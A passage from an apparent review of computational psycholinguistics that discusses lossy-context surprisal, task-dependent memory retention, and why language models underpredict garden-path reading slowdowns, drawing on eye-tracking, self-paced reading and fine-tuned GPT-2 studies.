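Every effect went in the direction the lossy-context model predicted. Some estimates are imprecise. For example, the 297-millisecond estimate has a 95 percent interval from 34 to 566. Theories in which difficulty depends on the distance between linked words predict the effect of the third clause but none of the others. Larger versions of GPT-2 made the same predictions as the medium one, so a better language model with perfect memory would probably not have closed the gap.

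A simpler model that kept every word with equal probability predicted the speed-up from "fact" but not the effect of the third clause. Another that kept only the last few words, like the truncated models described earlier, predicted the effect of the third clause but not the speed-up from "fact", presumably because the first noun was outside its window.

In a third experiment, people were asked to finish sentences such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…". Many left out one of the three verbs the sentence needed, more often after nouns like "report" than after nouns like "fact". The difference appeared in English, Spanish and German, with 60 to 80 participants per language. These completions are evidence of what people expect that doesn't rely on response times.

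The evidence is more about the direction of the effects than their size. The effect of depth may not be general. Nusbaumer and colleagues, who tested a different type of clause, found that readers were faster at the main verb after two nested clauses than after one. Hahn and colleagues did not test interference between similar nouns, the main concern of cue-based retrieval. Timkey and Linzen see their single-head model as compatible with Hahn and colleagues' approach, since it also learns to use a limited memory for prediction.

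### Different tasks, different retention rates

If the amount a reader remembers depends on the task, one model could explain why experiments with the same sentences disagree. McCurdy and Hahn (2024), in *Lossy Context Surprisal Predicts Task-Dependent Patterns in Relative Clause Processing*, tested this on the two kinds of relative clause at the centre of Ryu and Lewis's theory:

- "The director that admired the dancer"
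- "The director that the dancer admired"

The second is harder, but studies differ on where readers slow down. In Maze experiments they slow down at "the", as surprisal theory predicts, and in eye-tracking experiments at "admired", as memory theories predict.

McCurdy and Hahn first extended the model to work with word fragments, because 8 percent of their test sentences contained a word the original did not recognise. They then used filler sentences, which experimenters mix in with the sentences of interest, to find which retention rate (the share of the previous 20 words the model keeps) best fit human data. One set of fillers had Maze, eye-tracking and self-paced reading data, so differences in the text could not explain differences between the tasks. On this set, a rate of 40 percent fit the Maze data best, and 20 percent fit the other two best. For fillers from the Maze study of relative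 clauses, the best fit was 60 to 70 percent.

They chose 60 percent for the Maze task and 20 percent for eye tracking before computing predictions for the relative clauses. The table compares reading of the harder clause with reading of the easier one at each word.

| Word | Maze data | Model at 60% | Eye-tracking data | Model at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | slower | slower | no reliable difference | slower |
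| "dancer" | no difference | slightly faster | faster | much faster |
| "admired" | not slower | not slower | slower | slower |

The model correctly predicts the reading pattern at the verb in both tasks. It also predicts the speed-up at "dancer" in eye tracking, which neither surprisal theory nor memory theories had predicted. Its prediction for "the" in eye tracking is wrong. McCurdy and Hahn suspect spillover, because "the" comes straight after the verb in the easier clause, so leftover effort from the verb may hide the difference.

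Spillover is also the main rival explanation for the slowdown at "admired". A second eye-tracking experiment included estimates of the spillover at each word. Subtracting these estimates did not remove the slowdown. The 20 percent model predicted this slowdown, but the 60 percent model predicted the opposite.

With low retention, a single measure predicts slowdowns at both "the" and the verb, whereas Ryu and Lewis needed surprisal for one and attention entropy for the other.

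McCurdy and Hahn argue that people remember more in the Maze task because they need the context to choose the right word. One could have argued the opposite, since harder tasks often leave people with less memory to spare. But results from Kajikawa and colleagues' context windows and from the inner layers of transformers also suggest that people use more context in the Maze task.

The filler data also allow a direct comparison with a standard transformer, because a model that keeps every word gives the same surprisals as GPT-2 medium. Retention rates far below 100 percent fit the data better, even with word length and frequency in the regression. On average, the best rate's AIC was at least 10 points lower than the others' (lower is better), which here means about 5 units of log-likelihood. GPT-2 small is a stronger baseline, though, because it usually predicts reading times better than GPT-2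 medium. The fillers are also isolated sentences, some with embedded clauses, so forgetting may not help as much on novels or newspaper articles.

### Noise instead of missing words

Hahn and colleagues' model either keeps a word intact or loses it completely. People may instead store every word, but some more precisely than others. Xu and Futrell (2026), in *Strategic resource allocation in memory encoding*, argue that readers should store the most surprising words most precisely, because they can restore predictable words from their knowledge of the language.

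Suppose a reader has four units of memory to divide between a surprising word and a predictable one. The chance of misremembering the surprising word is 0.60 with one unit, 0.35 with two and 0.20 with three. For the predictable word, the chances are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. An equal split gives a total error of 0.45, while three units for the surprising word and one for the predictable word give 0.35. At the best split, moving a little memory from either word to the other would not reduce the total.

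Xu and Futrell's account differs from Hahn and colleagues' in two ways. In Hahn and colleagues' network, a word's chance of being remembered doesn't depend on its context, so "diplomat" has the same chance whether or not the reader expected it. Their network also keeps what helps to predict the next words, whereas Xu and Futrell start from the goal of remembering past words accurately.

If people remember surprising words better, the distance between two linked words should matter less when the earlier one was unexpected. Xu and Futrell found this pattern in texts people produced and in reading data, but it varied considerably between languages.

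In *Memory efficiency and resource-rational encoding in sentence processing*, Xu, Dillon and Futrell (2026) built imprecise storage into transformers. They added random noise at adjustable rates to the hidden representations, the lists of numbers the network computes for each word. They trained the models to predict the next word as well as possible within a limit on the total precision of what the models encoded, so a model could store some things accurately only by storing others roughly.

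The limit improved the fit to human reading times. It also made the models' representations of the context more compressed and more categorical, meaning that they preserved fewer fine distinctions and fell into more clearly separated groups. Noise may explain why. If two kinds of word have stored values 0.2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model will confuse them about 31 percent of the time. If the values are 1.0 apart, the error rate falls below 1 percent. A model with limited precision therefore does best when it stores the values for a few important distinctions far apart and drops the other distinctions. For predicting a verb, it may be worth storing whether the subject was singular, but not whether it was a violinist or a cellist.

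Xu and colleagues found an improved fit, whereas Thamma and Heilbron's fading memory made the fit worse and Bu and colleagues found no significant gain. The latter two studies limited which earlier words attention could reach, while Xu's team limited how precisely the network stored them. Xu and colleagues conclude that research on memory in reading should treat retrieval and storage separately. As with short context windows, the gain might come from less confident predictions rather than a more human-like memory. A model without noise but with equally flat probabilities would be a useful control.

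### The adjustable rate

Retention and noise rates are extra numbers that researchers can tune, and changing them can have a large effect. In the relative clauses, lowering retention from 60 to 20 percent replaces the pattern that surprisal theory predicts with the one that memory theories predict. Because the model can produce either pattern, matching one of them is weak evidence for the model unless the rate was set independently of that result.

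Futrell and colleagues acknowledge that the way memory loses information is the "major free parameter" of their theory. They do constrain it in one way, because information about a word cannot grow over time unless later words supply it again. This rules out some kinds of memory but does not fix the rate of forgetting.

Hahn and colleagues' model has one free parameter, the average number of words kept, because training on Wikipedia determines everything else. They computed predictions for averages from 0 to 20 words. With about 17 or more, the model behaves like ordinary surprisal. With about four or fewer, its predictions for two and three clauses are flat. The human pattern appears anywhere in between, so their choice of 10 words for the main comparison was not finely tuned.

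McCurdy and Hahn's safeguard is stronger, because they chose the rates on filler sentences and tested them on other sentences. They could apply it only partly to eye tracking, where they had to take the rate from a different experiment. The Maze rates also varied more than a property of the task should. They were 40 percent for one set of fillers and 60 to 70 percent for another. McCurdy and Hahn suggest that the second experiment used a more demanding version of the task.

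Fixing the rate for each task also makes a testable prediction. The original version of the model best fits the eye-tracking and self-paced data for the fillers when it keeps three of the 20 words. At that rate, it predicts almost no difference between "fact" and "report" in the nested sentences. If an eye-tracking study of those sentences still finds a large difference, no single rate can account for both the fillers and the nested sentences.

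Hahn and colleagues propose fitting the retention rate separately for each reader and comparing it with established measures of individual differences. If people with better memories turned out to have higher rates, researchers could set each reader's rate from a memory test before looking at reading times.

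## Garden-path sentences and the number of parses held in memory

Readers may lose track of possible sentence structures as well as words. Someone who settles on one structure too early gets stuck when a later word rules it out, as in a garden-path sentence. Standard language models predict that these sentences are only slightly harder than normal ones, which underestimates how hard people find them. One proposed explanation is that the models keep track of more possible structures than people do.

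### Three kinds of garden path

In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb. The word "remained" rules this out, and the sentence makes sense only if somebody fed the lamb to the girl. The garden-path effect is the extra time people take to read such a sentence compared with an unambiguous version.

In an early test, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that surprisal from LSTMs predicted a garden-path effect, but one that was far too small. They had at most 224 readers for each set of sentences, too few to rank the types of ambiguity reliably. For *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, using 24 sentences for each of three types of garden path. The last column shows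 how much longer readers took on "relatively", the word after "remained", than in the unambiguous version.

| Ambiguity | Garden-path sentence | What removes the ambiguity | Reading people try first | Slowdown (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main verb or reduced relative clause | "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" | "who was" before "fed" | the girl gave the lamb food | 202 |
| transitive or intransitive verb | "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" | a comma after "attacked" | the girl attacked the lamb | 150 |
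| direct object or embedded sentence | "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" | "that" after "found" | the girl located the lamb | 64 |

The disambiguating word and the two words after it were the same across the three types, so the words themselves cannot explain the ranking. Each person also read 40 ordinary sentences from the Provo corpus.

Many readers never recovered from their initial misreading. Only 44 percent of answers to questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" were correct for the "fed" sentences, and 37 percent for the "attacked" sentences. The extra reading time therefore includes both failed and successful attempts to understand the sentences.

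### The size of the gap

Surprisal theory assumes that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in every sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated that amount from the ordinary sentences alone and applied it to the garden-path sentences. With surprisal from GPT-2 small, each bit added 1.12 milliseconds of reading time on the word itself, 1.12 on the next word, and 0.58 and 0.24 on the two after that.

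Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified version of the resulting prediction for the "fed" sentences. Over the three words starting at "remained", GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version, and each bit costs roughly 2 milliseconds:

$$4 \text{ bits} \times 2 \text{ ms per bit} = 8 \text{ ms}$$

Readers slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds over the same words, nearly 40 times the 8 milliseconds predicted at 2 milliseconds per bit. Smith and Levy's higher rate of 3.75 milliseconds per bit would predict only 15 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds needs 150 extra bits, so the ambiguity would have to make these words about 10⁴⁵ times less likely. Neither GPT-2 nor the LSTM in the study correctly predicted which of the three types of garden-path sentence readers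 would find harder than the others.

### Why fewer parses should mean more surprise

A model can underestimate the slowdown if the correct structure is still available when "remained" arrives. The probability of a word *w* is an average over the possible parses *s* of the words so far, weighted by how likely each parse is:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{context})\; P(w \mid s, \text{context})$$

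Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The girl fed the lamb" the main-verb reading has a probability of 0.95 and the reduced relative 0.05. Suppose also that "remained" has a probability of 0.00001 under the main-verb reading and 0.01 under the reduced relative, and that its probability in the unambiguous sentence is also 0.01.

| Readings kept | Probability of "remained" | Surprisal (bits) | Extra surprisal over the unambiguous sentence (bits) |
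|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.00051 | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| only the main verb | 0.00001 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

Dropping the unlikely parse more than doubles the predicted garden-path effect. Jurafsky explained garden-path effects this way in 1996, proposing that people keep only a limited set of parses and that the limit can be estimated from reading data. Standard transformers have no explicit parses, but several studies suggest that they can represent more than one structure at once. Timkey and colleagues' parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis is that models keep more of these structures than people do.

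The idea is limited because, once the correct reading is gone, the surprisal of "remained" depends only on the probability the model gives it under the wrong reading. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the 10 extra bits in the example predict a slowdown of only 20 milliseconds.

### Twenty parsers and twelve beam widths

Nobody can directly set the number of parses in GPT-2, so Timkey and colleagues used RNNGs, whose beam width fixes how many parses remain at each word. They trained 20 models, with five random seeds for each combination of parsing strategy (top-down or left-corner) and training corpus (the 100 million words of BabyLM or 42 million words from BLLIP). They used an automatic parser to produce the training trees. They left out bottom-up parsing because its partial parses do not distinguish between the two readings of the "fed" and "found" sentences before the disambiguating word.

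They ran the models with 12 beam widths from 1 to 1,000 parses. Between words, every model could try 1,000 partial parses, so the experiment varied how many parses a model kept but not how many it could try. When trained on BabyLM, the models parsed *Wall Street Journal* text well, with accuracy scores of 92.3 out of 100 for left-corner parsing and 89.0 for top-down parsing.

Beam width alone does not guarantee that a model has or lacks the correct parse. Several parses can share the wrong reading, for example one in which the lamb is the whole object and another in which a description of the lamb follows. Even with 1,000 parses, the models quite often kept none with the correct reading. The researchers therefore added two artificial conditions:

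- **Forced garden path.** They took the 1,000 parses of the ambiguous sentence, sorted them by hand and calculated surprisal from the parses with the wrong reading only.
- **Fully parallel.** They replaced the ambiguous verb with an unambiguous one, such as "given" for "sent", and let the model parse that sentence. They then put the original verb back into the resulting structures and added them to the beam, so that the correct reading was always available.

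The first condition sets an upper bound on what a parse limit can achieve, and the second models a reader who never discards the correct structure.

Measured in bits, the results partly support the hypothesis. The garden-path effect was largest with 2 to 10 parses in memory and shrank to a stable level as the beam widened. Before the disambiguating word, the correct reading had a smaller share of the probability in narrow beams, as the hypothesis requires. The effect was also consistently larger in the forced condition than in the fully parallel one.

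A beam of one parse gave the smallest effect, which contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis. The researchers found that these parses were poor in both the ambiguous and the unambiguous sentences, so "remained" was about equally surprising in both. An RNNG with one parse is therefore not a good model of a person who commits to a single sensible reading. The forced condition is a closer match.

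The models predicted much smaller slowdowns, in milliseconds, than human readers showed. This was true for every beam width, both artificial conditions, all three sentence types, both parsing strategies and both training texts. Even forcing a model to follow the garden-path parse left a large gap.

### What the beam widths show about readers

The forced condition, in which the researchers removed the correct reading by hand, is the strongest evidence against a parse limit as the whole explanation. No rule for dropping parses can do more than that. Other methods, such as Jurafsky's rule of dropping parses that are much less probable than the best one, would change which parses survive but not how surprising "remained" is under each of them.

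The underlying problem is that the models do not rule out a word even when it is ungrammatical under the parse they hold. One likely reason is that softmax gives every word some probability, and the training text contains enough odd sentences to keep that probability from becoming tiny. People may treat a word that cannot fit as an error to fix rather than as a rare word.

Surprisal from wider beams fit the ordinary sentences better, with most of the improvement coming below about 25 parses, but beams of 2 to 10 produced the largest garden-path effects. This is another conflict, because if a person's limit is fixed, the same beam width should best predict ordinary reading and produce the largest garden-path effects. Left-corner models fit ordinary sentences better than top-down ones at every width, and most clearly at narrow widths, which resembles the result for Japanese.

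This conflict is weaker evidence than the forced condition. A wide beam gives more accurate word probabilities, and at this scale of training, models that predict words better usually fit reading times better. So the fit could improve with beam width even if readers kept only a few parses. There were also few ordinary sentences, and the researchers measured fit on the same data they used to estimate the regressions.

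### The case for a separate reanalysis step

Timkey and colleagues conclude that a full explanation will probably need some mechanism beyond word prediction. Their main candidate is reanalysis, in which readers notice that the structure they have built doesn't fit the sentence and build another. Surprisal would account for the normal difficulty of processing a word, and reanalysis would add further difficulty. They suggest that a parser that holds few parses could still model the normal difficulty and detect when reanalysis is needed. A sudden rise in surprisal, perhaps relative to a word's frequency, would indicate that none of the current parses can accommodate the word. The parser would not predict how much difficulty reanalysis adds.

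Self-paced reading cannot separate these stages, because each word disappears when the next one appears, so readers cannot look back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people who read the same benchmark sentences. They separated trials in which the eyes moved on to the next word from trials in which they went back to an earlier one. Forward reading time is the time spent on a word before the eyes move on. Regressive go-past time covers only the trials in which the eyes went back, and includes both the time spent on the word and the time spent rereading.

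They compared these measures with 409 sets of surprisal values from language models, including transformers, Mamba, LSTMs, RNNGs that hold 1 to 1,000 parses in memory, and two models that forget words. The table shows the garden-path effect averaged over the three types of sentence.

| Measure | Word | Readers | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward reading time | disambiguating word | +17 ms | +12 ms |
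| forward reading time | next word | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| share of readers' exits that go backwards | disambiguating word | +92% | +8% |
| share of readers' exits that go backwards | next word | +102% | +21% |
| regressive go-past time | disambiguating word | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| regressive go-past time | next word | +584 ms | +29 ms |

Surprisal predicted most of the slowdown when readers kept reading forward, but very little of the rereading. Adding explicit syntax, a parse limit, or the loss of words from memory did not close the gap between these predictions and human reading. Larger transformers with more training consistently predicted smaller garden-path effects, so a better language model would probably widen the gap.

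The researchers also tested whether surprisal could predict garden-path reading times if reading time rose faster than linearly with surprisal. They compared disambiguating words with words of about the same GPT-2 surprisal in ordinary sentences. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, the average regressive go-past time on the following word was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden paths. A single curve cannot assign both times to the same surprisal, so changing its shape cannot help unless the surprisals also change.

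The match in forward reading is less informative. Whether a reader looks back is part of the outcome, so the trials in which readers only moved forward may include many people who already had the right structure in mind or never noticed the problem. Their small slowdown may not measure how long disambiguation takes. The estimate of the slowdown is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 27 milliseconds at the disambiguating word. In the "fed" sentences, readers slowed by 33 milliseconds on the next word even when they moved forward, three times what GPT-2 predicted.

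Huang and colleagues also tested grammatical errors that no other parse can repair, such as "the doctors stops working". These errors slowed readers by 57 milliseconds on the next word, about as much as the "found" sentences and much less than the "fed" and "attacked" ones. The harder garden paths therefore seem to slow readers more than noticing that a word does not fit, though readers may also spend some time trying to make sense of an error.

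### Measuring the change of structure

If reanalysis is the missing source of difficulty, it might be measurable without word probabilities. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) measures how much each new word changes a parser's probabilities for the sentence's possible structures.

A word's surprisal already includes the relative entropy between the probabilities of the readings before and after that word. In the invented example with both readings kept, "remained" has a surprisal of 10.9 bits. It raises the probability of the reduced relative from 0.05 to 0.98, which gives a relative entropy of 4.1 bits. The other 6.8 bits measure how unexpected the word is once the structure is known. Two words that change the probabilities of the readings equally can therefore differ greatly in surprisal.

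Their parser predicts the structure of the whole sentence at every word, with placeholders for the words that have not appeared. This resembles the reading task, in which a row of dashes showed people how long the sentence was. They measured how much the predicted structures changed from word to word using a family of measures that includes relative entropy, with an adjustable setting that gives more or less weight to the most probable structures.

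The syntactic measure ranked the three types of garden path correctly, even when Zhou and colleagues estimated its effect from ordinary sentences alone. Surprisal did not rank them correctly. The syntactic measure matched human reading best in settings that gave more weight to the most probable structures, which Zhou and colleagues think could reflect people keeping only a few parses. But the predicted slowdowns were still too small, and within each type the measure explained differences between individual sentences no better than the other measures did. It appears to capture which kinds of sentence require the most restructuring, but not how long the restructuring takes.

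### Early layers for ordinary text, late layers for garden paths

A transformer's inner layers may also contain the right expectations even when its final output does not reflect them. On ordinary text, the inner layers of large transformers often predict reading times better than the last layer. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, tested whether this also holds for the benchmark sentences. They calculated surprisal at every layer of 19 transformers from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the largest with 66 billion parameters, and used the ordinary sentences to convert it into milliseconds of reading time.

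Later layers predicted larger garden-path effects than early layers and so came closer to the slowdown seen in readers, the reverse of the pattern for ordinary text. Early layers gave "remained" almost the same surprisal in both versions of the sentence. No layer of any model predicted the full slowdown.

Early layers probably fail because they rely on nearby words, and "the lamb remained" is a good sequence. The models with short context windows must have the same weakness. In all three types of sentence, the two words before "remained" are "the lamb" in both the ambiguous and the unambiguous version. A model with a two-word context window therefore cannot predict a garden-path effect on "remained", although such models are among the best predictors of gaze durations in Dundee.

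Kuribayashi and colleagues then measured how well each layer's surprisal fit the reading times of the five words around the disambiguation. In the ambiguous versions of the three garden-path types, the fit improved with depth in 54 of 57 combinations of model and sentence type. For the largest Pythia model and the "fed" sentences, the correlation between depth and fit was 0.88 in the ambiguous version and −0.83 at the same words in the unambiguous version. They suggest that people usually read with shallow predictions, as early layers do, and switch to deeper processing when a sentence becomes difficult.

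The switch is less clear for the "attacked" sentences, where the same Pythia model's fit also improved with depth in the unambiguous version (0.78), even though readers should have had nothing to repair. Each correlation is also based on only 24 sentences. In addition, a transformer runs all its layers on every word, so nothing in it corresponds to a reader changing strategy partway through.

They also tried to measure the switch by comparing the first and last layers' predictions at each word. A larger difference was associated with slower reading, and in some conditions it explained variation in reading times that surprisal did not. But it predicted garden-path effects of less than 10 milliseconds, so it did not explain the slowdown either.

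### Training GPT-2 on the slowdown

All these results come from models trained to predict text, but a different set of word probabilities could in principle produce the right effects. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a model in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the benchmark sentences so that the models' surprisal would predict people's reading times.

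For each batch of sentences, the procedure had three steps:

1. Estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal costs, using only words outside the disambiguating regions.
2. Use these rates to predict the reading times of all the words, including the disambiguating ones.
3. Change the network to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

They also penalised any change in the rates from step 1. Without the penalty, the network could inflate its predictions for garden paths by lowering surprisal on ordinary words, which raises the estimated reading time per bit.

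Because the benchmark is small, they repeated the training 23 times, each time holding out one sentence pair of each type for testing. The training sets averaged 1,645 words and shared no ambiguous verbs or disambiguating words with the held-out sentences. The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 small predicted on the word after "remained" for held-out sentences.

| Type of sentence | Before training on reading times | After |
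|---|---|---|
| "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| "attacked" | 15% | 73% |
| "found" | 19% | 83% |

The tuned model also ranked the three types correctly. In all three sizes, tuning improved the fit to reading times on Natural Stories, Brown and UCL, although the tuning used garden-path sentences and not these corpora. Performance on other measures fell modestly. The perplexity of GPT-2 small on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, about 0.6 bits on average, and its BLiMP accuracy fell from 82 to 80 percent.

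GPT-2 small seems to have learned something more general than which constructions are difficult. When Yoshida and colleagues trained it on "fed" sentences alone, its predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for "found" sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds for "attacked" sentences.

The researchers also checked whether their method could make surprisal fit any slowdown at all. They trained the models on relative clauses such as "The reporter that the senator attacked", in which people slow down at the verb, probably because they have to retrieve "the reporter". The best model reproduced only 22 percent of that slowdown, and training worsened the fit to ordinary text in most cases, which suggests that the method cannot fit every slowdown. However, unlike the garden-path test, the relative-clause test left out the effects of preceding words on reading time, so the two tests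 are not quite equivalent.

### What the tuned model settles

The tuned GPT-2 from Yoshida and colleagues produces word probabilities that explain most garden-path effects and still predict ordinary reading. The failure of models trained only on text therefore does not prove that surprisal cannot explain these effects, although researchers had treated the failure of every available model as strong evidence that it cannot.

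This does not mean that people have these probabilities in their heads, because the model learned from the slowdowns it was supposed to explain. If those slowdowns come from reanalysis, training would have built the extra reading time into the surprisals. A model with a parse limit or a memory limit has to predict the slowdown from its own mechanism, so its success would be better evidence of how people read.

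Another reason for caution is that the predicted slowdown for the "fed" sentences grew about tenfold. If the slowdown per bit of surprisal stayed the same, the extra surprisal would have to grow from roughly 4 bits to 40, meaning the ambiguity would make the disambiguating words about a trillion times less likely. The penalty limits how far the slowdown per bit can drift during training, but the researchers estimated this rate again from the ordinary sentences for the final test, so part of the gain may come from a higher rate.

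Yoshida and colleagues themselves note that surprisal theory may be impossible to disprove if researchers can train a network in any way they like. The theory holds that some set of probabilities predicts reading times, but it doesn't specify which sets count as human expectations. They suggest restricting how the probabilities arise, for example by training only on natural text in the amounts a person encounters. They also suggest requiring that the competing parses really exist in the brain, which would make the theory incompatible with a reanalysis step that builds the correct structure only after the first one fails.

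The eye-tracking data could provide a more immediate test. On trials where readers move forward, ordinary GPT-2 surprisal already predicts a slowdown of 12 milliseconds on the disambiguating word, close to the observed 17 milliseconds. A model with several times more surprisal on that word should predict a much larger slowdown on those trials, unless it also predicts a much smaller slowdown per bit. If its predicted slowdown is too large, its probabilities reflect the time spent rereading and do not describe what readers expect.
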